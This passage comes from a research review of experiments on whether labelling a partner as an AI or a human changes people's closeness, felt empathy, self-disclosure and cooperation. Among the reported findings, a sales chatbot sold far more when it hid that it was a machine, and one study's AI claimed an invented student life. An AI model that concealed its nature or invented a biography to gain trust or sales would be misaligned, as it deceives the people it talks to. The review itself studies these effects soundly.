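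In the table, the growth figures and the first two end scores are published, and the rest are calculations.

| Who wrote the replies | Label | Closeness at start | Growth | Closeness at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | A person | 2.78 | 1.07 | 3.85 |
| An AI | A person | 3.15 | 1.33 | 4.48 |
| A person | An AI | 2.66 | 1.03 | 3.69 |
| An AI | An AI | 2.72 | 1.02 | 3.74 |

The two groups with true labels, in the first and last rows, ended 0.11 points apart (d of about 0.06). With groups of this size, the true difference could be around half a point in either direction, so the result can't establish that people bond equally with an AI and a human when they know which is which.

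### "Only when labelled as human"

AI replies scored 0.63 points higher than human replies when both were labeled as human, and about 0.05 points higher when both were labeled as AI. The paper's title presents this as an advantage that exists only when the AI passes for human. That claim requires the two leads to differ by more than chance would produce, but Kleinert and colleagues' test of this (the interaction between writer and label) was not significant (p = 0.155). The difference was about 0.58 points, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.2 to 1.4.

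Finding a significant difference in one group but not in another does not show that the groups differ. Here the starting scores further weaken the case for a difference. Before anyone had read a deep-talk answer, the group that read the AI's replies under a human label already had the highest closeness of the four, which accounts for about half of the 0.58.

The AI label lowered closeness by 0.74 points when an AI wrote the replies and by 0.16 points when a human did. This difference may be real, but the data are also consistent with a label that lowers closeness equally in both cases. A study several times larger could distinguish these possibilities.

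### How much was first impression?

Subtracting the growth in closeness from the final score gives a baseline of 2.96 (4.17 − 1.21) among people told that their partner was human and 2.69 (3.72 − 1.03) among people told that it was an AI. About 60% of the final 0.45-point gap (0.27 points) was therefore already present at baseline, when participants knew only the label and the partner's name, age, home and subject. The remaining 0.18 points appeared during the deep talk, but its interval of about −0.1 to 0.4 includes zero. The supplement similarly describes growth under the AI label as "somewhat lower".

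The split is rough. If baseline scores varied as much as final scores, the interval for the 0.27 gap runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, so the gap could be due to chance. But if the estimate is close to the truth, most of the label effect came from what people thought about AI when they arrived. They may have disliked the idea of getting to know a program, or just found it odd to pick overlapping circles for themselves and a piece of software.

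If people discount an AI's emotional words because they think nobody is feeling anything, as in the theories of authenticity and mind perception, the gap between the human and AI labels should widen when the partner describes its feelings. It widened only a little, if at all. This is weak evidence against those theories, because under them the label should matter most when the partner offers sympathy, and the replies described the partner's own feelings without offering sympathy for the participant's.

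### Did the AI reveal more?

Kleinert and colleagues attribute the AI's lead in closeness during deep talk to its greater self-disclosure. By the word count described earlier, self-disclosing words made up 38% of the AI's deep-talk replies and 32% of the human partners' replies, and replies from both were about equally long. People tended to feel closer to partners whose replies had a higher share of these words (a correlation of 0.24).

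The answers to the question about crying illustrate this pattern. The AI gave a stranger more personal detail: its Anna had cried in front of her mother over a breakup, and alone over a sad book. The human Anna wrote that she doesn't generally cry in front of other people and thought the last time was "about six or seven months ago".

On other questions the human writers revealed more. When asked what she would change about her upbringing, the AI's Sarah wished she had spent more time in nature. The human Sarah wished both her parents had gone to therapy before having children, and added that they should never have run a business together. The AI's Thomas said his most valuable memory was climbing Kilimanjaro, and the human Thomas said it was visiting his dying grandfather. The AI's replies are full of "I", "my friends" and "love", which the software counts, so the AI's score may mostly reflect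 a warm and wordy style.

Deep talk also had only twelve partners, six human and six AI. Anything that set the AI's replies apart from the human ones, such as their cheerfulness or neat sentences, would also correlate with closeness. *10 questions to fall in love with a chatbot* (Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues, 2026), a related experiment on closeness with language models, found that people's reactions depended on how good and humanlike they thought the responses were.

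Kleinert and colleagues suggest that the AI opens up more because, unlike a person, it risks nothing by doing so. The setting may also have led the human writers to reveal less. They sat in a room with nine other students of the same gender, knew that one of those students would later read their answers, and had been asked to spend no more than 90 seconds on each, so it made sense to answer vaguely about crying. People writing alone at home to someone they would never meet might have revealed more, and would have been a fairer comparison for the AI.

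Participants also used a slightly higher share of self-disclosing words when their partner was the AI (34.8% against 33.3%, p = 0.049). Kleinert and colleagues write in their discussion that participants' self-disclosure went along with greater closeness, but the correlation in their results was small and not significant (0.12, p = 0.139).

### Did people make less effort?

Kleinert and colleagues suggest that differences in effort explain the label effect. People told their partner was an AI wrote an average of 182 words over the eight questions, while those told it was human wrote 198 (p = 0.022). People who wrote more also felt closer to their partner, with a correlation of 0.26.

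The difference in length is too small to explain most of the gap. Even if the correlation existed entirely because writing more made people feel closer, 17 extra words would add only about 0.12 points of closeness, roughly a quarter of the 0.45-point gap. People could also have written more because they already felt closer. And part of the gap existed at baseline, before people had answered any of the eight questions.

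People used the same share of self-disclosing words, 34.1%, with either label. So there was no sign that people confide more in an AI because it can't judge them, or less because it can't care. Kleinert and colleagues had avoided questions likely to stir up strong negative feelings, so few answers would have been about things people are ashamed of.

Kleinert and colleagues also found that, among participants whose partner was labeled as human, those who cared more about the welfare of people and nature (a value psychologists call universalism) felt closer to their partner. There was no such link when the partner was labeled as an AI. The result was exploratory (p = 0.043), and they ask for further studies to confirm it.

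### An AI with a student's biography

Participants with the AI label then read that their partner was 25, lived in a shared flat and studied a subject such as law or medicine. It also told them about its friends, its upbringing and the last time it cried. General-purpose chatbots don't usually claim any of this unless asked to play a character. An AI that made up a childhood may have put some participants off, in which case the experiment overstates how much an ordinary AI label reduces closeness. Others may have enjoyed the invented life as fiction and felt closer than they would to a chatbot that talked about itself truthfully. The experiment can't separate these reactions from the effect of the label.

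Half of the people with the AI label were reading human answers, and the paper doesn't mention asking them whether they believed the label. The researchers excluded six people for doubting that the exchange was live, all from Study 1, where everyone had the human label. If doubters feel less close, removing them only from the human-label side makes the label effect look slightly larger than it was.

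Language models have also changed a lot since February 2024. Kleinert and colleagues expect newer ones to do better, and they probably do write better. The label effect is harder to predict because it depends on attitudes to AI, which also change. Newer models could take part in the procedure live and respond to what people reveal. *MATE* (2025), a study of empathy in multi-turn conversations between people and language models, adapted the Fast Friends questions into 33 prompts in three stages, but dropped some tasks about the pair, such as naming three things the partners have in common.

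The participants were all heterosexual students aged 18 to 35, each paired with a partner of the same gender. Kleinert and colleagues excluded anyone who reported mental health problems or was in psychotherapy. Yet they suggest psychotherapy as one of the main uses for AI's skill in emotional conversation, and the press release mentions psychological support. People seeking that kind of help may respond to an AI label differently from healthy students paid €15 for an experiment of about 40 minutes.

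Closeness was also the only kind of bond the experiment could measure, because the researchers dropped their analysis of the trust game. A second closeness questionnaire gave similar results to the IOS scale. When Aron and colleagues checked seven weeks later, many of their pairs had spoken again. Kleinert and colleagues could not do a similar check, because each participant's partner was a set of stored answers.

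## Experiments that change only the label on a written message

In Kleinert and colleagues' study, participants wrote about themselves to a partner who never addressed anything they said. In a larger group of experiments, people describe a problem and get a single reply to it. Researchers label the reply as written by a person or an AI and compare how readers feel.

### Feeling heard by Bing Chat

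*AI can help people feel heard*, by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, reports the first clear test. The researchers recruited 540 people online and asked them to describe aloud a complicated situation in their lives, such as deciding whether to repair a truck or buy a new one, or nursing a partner who had been hit by a car. Participants also rated how strongly they felt six emotions, including sadness and anger. The researchers excluded 39 people who had said very little.

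Other online participants wrote some of the replies to people's stories and were told to make the speaker feel understood. Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, wrote the rest, and the researchers kept the replies similar in length. About 455 people then came back and read a reply to their own story, labeled as written by either another person or Bing Chat. About half of the labels were false.

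On seven-point scales, people rated how much the reply made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for. The average of these six ratings was their score for feeling heard. They also rated how accurate the reply was, how well the responder had understood them, and how connected they felt to the responder (a mix of closeness, connection and trust).

The Korean-language statistics course *실험 & 통계 분석 실습* reanalyzed the public data from Yin and colleagues. Ratings of feeling heard averaged 5.74 for the AI's replies and 5.17 for the human ones. They averaged 5.81 under the human label and 5.13 under the AI label. The AI label lowered ratings about equally for human-written replies (d = 0.51) and AI-written replies (d = 0.52). The interaction between writer and label, which was very uncertain in Kleinert and colleagues' data, was close to zero here (p = 0.94).

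The table gives the differences as effect sizes, with a plus sign where the AI or the AI label did better. The last column and the label effect on feeling heard come from the course, and the rest are calculated from the course's averages and spreads.

| Rating | AI's words against a person's | AI label against a human label | AI against a person, both truthfully labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the reply | +0.49 | −0.22 | +0.26 |
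| Responder understood me | +0.48 | −0.47 | +0.01 |
| Feeling heard | +0.41 | −0.49 | −0.08 |
| Connection to the responder | +0.38 | −0.57 | −0.17 |

The AI's words helped most with accuracy and least with connection, and the AI label hurt connection most and accuracy least. People who knew that Bing Chat had replied felt about as heard as people who knew that a person had. They may have felt a little less connected, but the interval for that gap runs from −0.44 to 0.10. None of the four gaps in the last column is statistically significant, although the one for accuracy comes close (p = 0.051).

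The figure for connection needs careful interpretation because the two groups answered different questions. People who saw the human label rated their closeness to a person, and people who saw the AI label rated their closeness to Bing. Some people in the AI group may have felt well supported but still thought it absurd to call themselves close to a chatbot.

Yin and colleagues also had outside raters judge the replies. The AI gave more emotional support and fewer practical suggestions than the human writers. In the rerun, people felt more heard when their reply contained more emotional support, while the amount of practical advice made no detectable difference. The AI label reduced how heard people felt by about as much for the most supportive replies as for the rest (p = 0.39 for a difference). This is slight evidence against the idea that people discount an AI mainly when it offers sympathy,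 but the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of sympathy.

The label also mattered less to people who liked Bing. In the course's regression, people with a neutral opinion of Bing felt 0.90 points less heard when the reply was labeled as AI. For people who put Bing two steps above neutral, the gap was only 0.08 points. One possible explanation is that the penalty is ordinary prejudice and will fade as people warm to chatbots. Another is that some participants liked Bing because they had just read a kind message under its name. The data file lists the question about Bing after the ratings of the reply, so this could have happened if participants answered in that order.

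### One writer, two labels

Rubin and colleagues ran nine studies with 6,282 people for *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, and language models wrote every reply. In the first study, they told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant. Each participant described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds and read a reply. People rated the reply as more empathic when they thought a person had written it (d = 0.34). With a difference of that size, a random person from the human-label group would give a higher rating than a random person from the AI-label group about 60 times in 100.

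The gap was larger (d = 0.43) for positivity resonance, a measure of mutual warmth, feeling uplifted together, and mutual trust and respect. This measure is closer to bonding than an empathy rating is, because it concerns the interaction between two people.

Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study at Stanford with 272 people and replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer Google model. Empathy averaged 9.15 out of 10 when replies were labeled as human and 8.46 when they were labeled as AI (d = 0.47). Positivity resonance averaged 77.6 and 69.7 out of 100 (d = 0.37). The AI label therefore lowered ratings again with a different model and research team, though people who believed an AI had written to them still rated its empathy highly.

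In these studies people learned who would answer before they wrote anything. People who expected an AI may have told shorter or more guarded stories, as the students in Shechtman and Horowitz's study did, which would have given the model less to respond to. The same model wrote the replies under both labels, but the replies differed, and this could explain part of the difference in ratings. It probably isn't the main cause, because participants in Yin and colleagues' study told their stories before they saw any label, and the penalty for the AI label was at least as large.

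Rubin and colleagues then varied the kind of empathy by prompting the model to write replies that stressed understanding the person's feelings, sharing those feelings or caring about the person's welfare. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, people rated the understanding replies almost the same under either label, but rated the other two kinds as more empathic when they thought a person had written them. Zhao's participants all read replies that mixed the three kinds, and they also gave the AI significantly lower ratings for sharing and caring but not for understanding (p = 0.078).

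Theories of authenticity and mind perception predict this pattern, and a general dislike of AI would not produce it. However, Festor and colleagues did not find it in their study of relationship advice. When the AI's texts were labeled as AI, readers rated them about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale for both understanding and motivation to help, and about 0.1 lower for sharing similar emotions. None of these differences was significant, and the readers were judging advice given to someone else.

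Rubin and colleagues also found that readers gave lower ratings to "human" replies that they suspected an AI had helped to write. Zhao expected the same and reported no significant effect. But Zhao tested whether suspicion lowered ratings more under the human label than under the AI label, which is harder to detect than an effect under the human label alone. In Zhao's published coefficients, each extra standard deviation of suspicion among people with the human label went with a rating about 0.31 points lower (standard error about 0.15, p roughly 0.03). So the replication gives some support to the original result. Zhao also wonders whether people are starting to accept that others use AI to write.

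Rubin and colleagues offered some participants a choice between an immediate reply from an AI and a later reply from a person. Many chose to wait, and ScienceBlog reports that some would have waited days or weeks. Some chose to wait even when the person would only read their story and not reply.

### When the AI label helps

*Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies of small humiliations, such as a rude remark or a social slight, with 3,341 American workers. In the first two, which simulated the encounter, people who believed that an AI was supporting them worried less about what the supporter thought of them and felt better afterwards than people who believed the supporter was human, whether a coworker or a stranger.

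Participants had also expected little empathy from an AI, so an AI that showed some tended to exceed their expectations, and they then judged its support more effective. This effect depends on low expectations, which Raveendhran and Foulk accept may change as people get used to AI support.

Their results conflict less with Rubin and colleagues' than they seem to, because the two studies measured different things. The pair asked how people felt about themselves after a slight, while Rubin and colleagues asked how much empathy a reply contained. Someone may prefer to tell a machine about an embarrassing day, feel better for it, and feel no closer to the machine. The slights were also minor. With a serious secret, both the fear of judgement and the wish for somebody to care could matter more.

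### Ten answers from a possible date

Szczuka and colleagues found no significant label effect in a mock matchmaking service. The 307 people in their analysis typed answers to ten questions adapted from the Fast Friends Procedure, then read answers from a supposed match, whom the researchers described as either a human or an AI. ChatGPT 3.5 had written all of the match's answers. Participants rated their closeness to the match on the seven-step IOS scale and their interest in love, friendship, sex and intimate interaction with the match. The researchers concluded that the label did not matter and that people responded to how good and humanlike the answers seemed.

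*10 Questions to Fall in Love with ChatGPT* (Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the averages. Closeness was 4.11 for matches labelled human and 3.85 for matches labelled AI, and interest was 3.17 and 3.00. Both differences are in the usual direction, with higher scores for the human label and a d of about 0.16. The 95% interval, from about −0.06 to 0.39, includes zero as well as the values from Kleinert and colleagues (0.24) and Rubin and colleagues (0.34).

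Szczuka and colleagues planned for 347 participants but fell short. With the sample they had, a simple comparison would detect a true effect of 0.34 about 84% of the time, and one of 0.24 only about 55% of the time. A null result is therefore some evidence against a label effect as large as Yin and colleagues', but hardly any against a small one.

Their statistical test is also narrower than the headline, because it compares the labels only after adjusting for how much participants liked the answers. They made this adjustment because liking predicted closeness far better than loneliness, age or attitudes to AI did. But participants knew the label when they rated the answers, and they liked the same answers less under the AI label (5.09 against 5.39). Each extra point of liking went with almost exactly one extra point of closeness, so the adjustment takes about 0.30 points off a closeness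 gap that was only 0.26.

The test shows that the label had no further effect once people liked the answers equally. It can't rule out an effect altogether, because the label may have made the answers less likeable. In Reis and Shaver's model, a label should work this way, by changing how people interpret a message.

Many participants had also missed or disbelieved the label. Szczuka and colleagues dropped 192 of their 543 recruits (35%) for misidentifying whether their match was human or AI, and suspect that people found it hard to picture an "AI persona" looking for love. Festor and colleagues dropped 288 of 931 people (31%) who could not recall what they had read about the author, even after three reminders, although that total includes a group who got no information about authorship. People skim text in apps as well as in paid studies, so app users may also miss such labels.

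The dating study dropped people who took a "human" profile for an AI's, presumably because it read like one, and people who took an "AI" profile for a person's. This probably did not hide a label effect. The remaining participants' impressions of the text matched its label, which should widen the gap between the two labels.

The setting may also explain part of the difference. Participants read a profile with fixed answers that offered them no sympathy, so they had received little care that an AI label could discredit. On the other hand, the future matters in romance, so Perry's signal theory would predict a large penalty. Yet people given an AI match rated their interest at 3.00, the middle of a five-point scale that covered love and sex. Some of them may have been judging the match as a character, much as a reader can be attracted to someone in a novel.

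### The size of the two effects

*AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, covers 23 studies and reaches two conclusions, which APS reports as the "AI advantage" and the "AI penalty". The review draws on *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*, which examines the two effects separately.

The next table compares the label effects. The figures for Festor and colleagues and for Szczuka and colleagues are calculated from their published averages.

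| Study | What people read | Rating | Cost of the AI label (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | A reply to their own problem | Connection | 0.57 |
| Yin and colleagues | A reply to their own problem | Feeling heard | 0.49 |
| Zhao | A reply to their own experience | Empathy | 0.47 |
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | A reply to their own experience | Empathy | 0.34 |
| Kleinert and colleagues | A student's answers about themselves | Closeness | 0.24 |
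| Festor and colleagues | Advice to somebody else | Satisfaction with the advice | About 0.2 for AI texts, 0.1 for human texts |
| Szczuka and colleagues | A dating profile | Closeness | 0.16 |

The AI label lowers ratings by roughly 0.35 to 0.55 when the message answers the reader's own trouble and by 0.1 to 0.25 when it doesn't. This fits the idea that people mind an AI most when they wanted somebody to care. But the studies also differ in country, year, model and questionnaire. Both closeness figures near the low end come from the IOS scale, which may be less sensitive to opinions about machines than questions on empathy are. A researcher could separate the two explanations by having people read a reply to their own problem, labeled as human or AI, and then fill in the IOS scale.

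Festor and colleagues report no significant main effect of the label, and readers' ratings depended much more on whether a person or an AI had actually written the advice. Still, advice labeled as human was rated more favorably than advice labeled as AI in all eight comparisons (four ratings, each for AI texts and human texts). These comparisons aren't independent, because the ratings come from the same people, and the researchers had set a strict significance threshold of p < 0.01. The label seems to have a small effect, but the study didn't establish it.

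The source effect is about as large as the label effect, but it favors AI. It ranges from 0.38 to 0.49 across Yin and colleagues' four ratings, and from 0.34 to 0.50 on the ratings where Festor and colleagues' AI texts did better, which did not include sharing the reader's emotions. These figures depend heavily on who the human writers are. Yin and colleagues' writers were untrained, as their university noted in its press release (USC, 2024), but according to APS Observer's *Teaching*, AI replies also score higher than those of trained people such as crisis-line responders.

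Doctors do especially badly in these comparisons. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, describes a comparison of answers to 195 patients' questions on an online forum. Clinicians who did not know the source rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'. Those physicians were answering strangers in their spare time, probably briefly, so the gap may be due as much to how busy they were as to the AI. A friend who knows the person in trouble would be harder for AI to match, but none of these experiments includes one.

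In an older study, the roles are reversed so that the reader feels empathy for a storyteller, and the label and the wording have opposing effects. *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences* (2024) reports that people who did not know who wrote the stories empathised more with human stories than with AI ones (4.01 against 3.83). Telling them widened the gap to 0.49 points. When ChatGPT instead wrote a story to match the reader's own, the AI story led by 0.34 points without a label and by a non-significant 0.09 with one. Honest labelling therefore shifted the balance against the AI by 0.31 points in the first case and 0.25 in the second, but the AI led only when its story was written to match the reader's.

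### What one message leaves out

A single message is a good way to isolate the effect of a label. The reader can't steer the exchange and the writer can't adapt, so the only difference is who the reader believes wrote the message. But the experiments end before a relationship can develop. In Reis and Shaver's model, closeness grows when a person who feels understood goes on to reveal more, whereas these participants revealed something once and then filled in a questionnaire.

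The label is also most noticeable in these experiments. Participants read that an AI wrote the reply and moments later rate how much it cared, which may prompt them to think about what AIs can feel. Someone who has talked to the same chatbot every evening for a month still knows it is an AI but may seldom think about it. The penalty could fade with habit, or it could equally grow if the user came to need something only a person could give. APS Observer notes that the studies in the review are mostly short and that few test whether culture or loneliness changes the results.

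Repetition might also weaken the AI's advantage in wording. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* sorts empathic language into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing and validating feelings, and compares 3,265 AI replies with 1,290 human ones. A single sequence of tactics fitted 83–90% of the AI replies, while the human replies were more varied.

The statistics course prints ten of Bing Chat's replies from Yin and colleagues' data, each to a different person. Eight contain the words "sounds like a very", followed by an adjective such as "difficult" or "stressful", and seven tell the person what they deserve. Each participant read only one reply. Someone who received similar replies every evening might feel less heard on the tenth evening than on the first, whether they thought a person or an AI was writing.

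## Live exchanges in which the partner is described as human or machine

A live partner reacts to what people say, so its behavior can affect how they respond to it, as well as its label. In the experiments below, people converse or play a game with a partner that researchers describe as either human or machine. Some of these experiments found that the label had no effect, and others found larger effects than any experiment with written replies.

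### A chatbot played by a person

In 2018 Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner published an experiment in which people talked to a partner either about a worry and how they felt about it, or about their schedule for the day. The researchers told some people in each group that the partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person. Every partner was actually a person because, as Ho explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, the chatbots of the time couldn't give good, specific replies to someone's troubles.

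People who had talked about a worry felt better, more optimistic, more understood and warmer toward their partner than people who had talked about their schedule. These gains were the same whether the partner was described as a chatbot or a person, and so was the amount people revealed. Ho's explanation is that people instinctively respond to a computer partner as they would to a human one, the idea behind Computers Are Social Actors.

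*Replika in the Metaverse*, an article on the companion app Replika, reports that the experiment had 98 participants, or about 25 in each of the four groups if the researchers split them evenly. Testing whether confiding helps equally under both labels means comparing two differences, and with groups that small the margin of error is about 0.8 standard deviations either way. Confiding in a supposed chatbot could therefore have helped considerably less than confiding in a supposed person without the experiment detecting it.

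Ho also noted that the result assumed a chatbot that could respond as well as a person, which did not exist in 2018. That assumption is much more reasonable now that language models write replies that strangers often rate above human ones, but people are also more familiar with chatbots. Ho's participants probably had little experience of chatbots that could hold a conversation, and some may have doubted that a program was giving them such sensible answers.

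### Good news and a supportive partner

In *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?* (2024), Folk, Yu and Dunn report a larger test, made up of two studies with 801 people in all. Participants shared good news with a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a human, and the partner responded either supportively or less supportively. The style of the response affected how people felt afterwards, but whether they believed the partner was a chatbot or a human did not.

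This null result deserves more weight than Ho's. If the two studies were about the same size and half the people in each had the chatbot label, each study had roughly a 93% chance of detecting an effect of 0.34, the size Rubin and colleagues found for empathy ratings, and about a 67% chance of detecting 0.24, the size Kleinert and colleagues found for closeness. So the label could still have had a small effect, but the studies would almost certainly have detected one as large as the 0.49 that Yin, Jia and Wakslak found for feeling heard.

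The topic may explain some of the gap. Someone who has just passed a driving test wants the other person to be pleased and perhaps to ask about it. A program can respond that way convincingly enough, and it matters less whether anyone would be there in a crisis.

In Study 2 of the same paper, 201 people had a conversation with either a supportive ChatGPT or a less supportive human, and those who talked to ChatGPT felt more social connection. Because the partners differed in supportiveness as well as in being human or AI, the study can't isolate the label effect or the source effect. If an AI label lowered connection by half a point and a lukewarm response lowered it by a whole point, ChatGPT would still score half a point higher. The study does show that an attentive chatbot can make people feel more connected than an inattentive person does.

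Folk's 2021 master's thesis, *Is a good bot better than a mediocre human?*, had already reported this for rapport, connection and mood before ChatGPT existed. The thesis covers four studies with 1,201 people. Some of these studies may also appear in the later paper, so the two should not count as independent confirmations.

Study 3 (401 people) found that the benefits of a chatbot relative to a human may shrink when the chatbot claims too much humanity. This makes it more likely that the invented student life in Kleinert and colleagues' experiment inflated the label effect. Folk has since become less positive about chatbots, concluding in a 2025 doctoral dissertation, *When, why and for whom do social chatbots provide feelings of social connection*, that AI companions may be "akin to social junk food", satisfying for a short time but harmful in the long term.

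### Sam and Chatbot D12

In *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots* (Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues, 2025), 22 adults talked to two partners in random order. One was described as a human research assistant named Sam and the other as "Chatbot D12", but both were the same chatbot using the same script, with questions about health, work, social life and personal goals. People wrote more to Sam, felt they had revealed more, found the conversation more comforting, and rated Sam as more capable of feeling and acting.

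According to Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, most participants suspected that both partners were chatbots. Laban, one of the researchers, told Dolan that people opened up more to Sam "even though almost everyone knew they were still talking to a chatbot". Laban concludes that the introduction produced the effect whether or not people believed it. If so, a name and a job title could change how people behave even when they aren't fooled by either, as Nass and Moon's account of politeness to computers would predict.

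A sample of 22 people provides only limited evidence. Because everyone met both partners, the test compares each person's two scores, which makes it more sensitive than a test on separate groups. Even so, with 22 people, a difference has to reach about 0.44 standard deviations (of the differences between a person's two scores) to be significant. If the true difference were 0.2 standard deviations, any significant result would overstate it at least twofold.

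The researchers also compared about nine outcomes, and not all favoured Sam. People rated D12 as slightly friendlier and wrote to it in more emotional language, while trust and overall quality did not differ significantly. With that many comparisons, one or two could be significant by chance.

Participants' beliefs may also have affected the results. Although most doubted that Sam was a person, a few may have believed it and written at length, and in a sample this small they could move the average. There would be too few believers to compare with the doubters. Other participants may have guessed what the experiment was about, since they met both "Sam" and "D12", who asked similar things in a similar way. I would treat the study more as a reason to ask participants early on what they believed than as an estimate of the effect of a human name.

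The larger experiments don't support its result on self-disclosure. In *Digital Confessions*, 286 people talked to a human or a chatbot who showed high or low empathy, and they rated what they had revealed as equally intimate with both kinds of partner. Ho's participants also revealed equal amounts to both. Kleinert and colleagues' students wrote slightly more to a supposed human but used the same share of self-disclosing words. People may write more to a partner they think is human without revealing anything more private.

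### Sales calls and silent bots

Ratings depend on what people are willing to report about a machine. Two experiments from 2019 instead measured how people behaved when they learned they were dealing with one.

In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo and colleagues studied more than 6,200 customers who received highly structured sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. When customers did not know that the caller was a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed what it was at the start of the call, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7%, so it sold about four-fifths as much as an inexperienced worker (0.203 × 4 ≈ 0.81). Customers were curt with the disclosed chatbot and judged it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, and the calls were much shorter.

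This effect is far larger than any label effect on written messages, but buying from a cold caller is very different from bonding with one. People have other reasons to end an automated sales call, and nothing to lose by doing so. The more useful finding is that the penalty was smaller when the chatbot revealed itself later in the call and among customers who had used AI before. Customers who find out late can also judge the chatbot by the few minutes of competent conversation they have already had.

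The other experiment used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In a common version, both get three points if they both cooperate and one point if they both defect. If only one cooperates, the defector gets five points and the cooperator gets none. Defecting always earns more points in a single round, so cooperation over many rounds depends on each player expecting the other to keep cooperating.

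In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of a game with either a person or a bot. About half were told truthfully which one their partner was, and the rest were told the opposite. Kleinert and colleagues used the same two-by-two design to study closeness. The bot, which could not talk, rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished prolonged defection.

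People cooperated slightly more with bots (46%) than with humans (41%), whatever they had been told. They cooperated less with any partner described as a bot, and disclosing that a partner really was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, which eliminated the bots' advantage. The label made no significant difference in the first round. In the second and third rounds, the odds that a player would cooperate were about 1.5 times as high if the partner was described as human, after adjusting for how often the partner had already cooperated. Players therefore seem to have given less credit to a supposed machine's cooperation once they saw it, rather than starting out determined to cheat it.

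Fifty rounds of good behaviour did not close the gap. The researchers told another 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot as if it were human, but these people cooperated no more than players who were not given this advice.

### Language models in economic games

Researchers have returned to the same question with language models, which can both play the game and talk about it. For *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five short games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a trust game. Sometimes ChatGPT made the decisions for the other player, a real person who kept the winnings.

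Players had the same reason to be generous whether a human or ChatGPT was deciding, which isn't true of most trust games with an AI. Even so, 74% trusted a human decision-maker in the trust game and only 62% trusted ChatGPT. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was 56% with a human and 49% with ChatGPT. Each person chose once for a human decision-maker and once for an AI, which may have drawn attention to the contrast and widened the gap.

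Other participants did not know whether a human or ChatGPT was deciding. They expected many players to hand over their decisions to ChatGPT, and 41% of decisions did go to it, yet they behaved about as well toward this uncertain partner as others did toward a known human. An index of how much their choices earned for the two players was 0.71, compared with 0.69 for decisions aimed at humans and 0.65 for decisions aimed at the AI. Apparently, people behave less well when told that their partner is an AI, but not when they know only that it might be. A few players may have behaved well in case the partner was a person.

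In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had thirty people each play 150 rounds against GPT-4 Turbo, which they introduced as a human for 50 rounds, a rule-based program for 50 and a language model for 50. Players cooperated 54.0% of the time when told their partner was human, 47.5% when told it was a rule-based program and 47.7% when told it was a language model. They also took about 14% longer to decide when told the partner was human than when told it was a language model.

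The difference is only just significant, and it came mostly from the 15 men. The setting may have added to it, because players sat in one glass room and could see the experimenter who acted as the human opponent in the other. The paper describes the order of the three opponents as random in one place, but elsewhere it puts the human in the third trial. If the human always came last, practice or fatigue could explain some of the six-point difference.

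None of these players could talk to their partner, but players in two experiments from 2026 could. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, recruited 1,152 Chinese students to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner and a short exchange of messages before each round. The partners were other students or versions of GPT-4 instructed to be selfish, cooperative or fair. The fair version gave weight to both sides' results, but slightly more to its own.

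When the students knew who their partners were, they cooperated about as much with the fair AI as with each other. The gap was 0.11 standard deviations and not significant, though with 144 people in each group the true gap could be about three times that. They cooperated clearly less with the always-cooperative AI (d = 0.52), which kept every promise it made. Wang and colleagues think the fair AI, which sometimes broke its word, behaved more like people do. Students may also have seen no risk in exploiting a partner that never retaliated.

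The ratings are the results relevant to bonding. Students thought the fair AI less able to feel than a human partner (d = 0.46), but found it much more likable (d = 0.99) and more trustworthy (d = 1.16). They still treated it a little worse, breaking promises to it more often than to other students. The AI could easily get better ratings than the human partners, who were strangers and often agreed to cooperate and then defected.

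The researchers repeated the experiment but told students only that their partners might be "intelligent machines or humans", and the main results held.

Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and kept people with the same partner for a whole game of unpredictable length. People cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds when they could not chat with it, 84% when they chatted once before the game, and 85% when they chatted before every round. People who chatted before every round with a human partner cooperated about 8 percentage points less than people did with the AI. The difference was borderline significant and had faded by the last three of the seven games.

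People used different strategies with human and AI partners. Against a human, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat (40% of players), which means copying the other player's last move. Against the AI, no one seemed to use it, and 40% cooperated every time, compared with 15% against a human. Anwar and Georgalos point out that the AI almost always opened by cooperating and rarely defected first, so players had few betrayals to respond to and the strategies are hard to tell apart. The players' behavior toward the AI sounds more like how people treat a reliable machine than like friendship.

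| Experiment | Could the players talk? | Cooperation with a partner known or said to be AI, compared with human |
|---|---|---|
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | No | About 10 points lower |
| Dvorak and colleagues | No | 7 points lower |
| Jiang and colleagues | No | 6 points lower |
| Wang and colleagues, fair AI | Yes | No significant difference |
| Wang and colleagues, always-cooperative AI | Yes | Lower (d = 0.52) |
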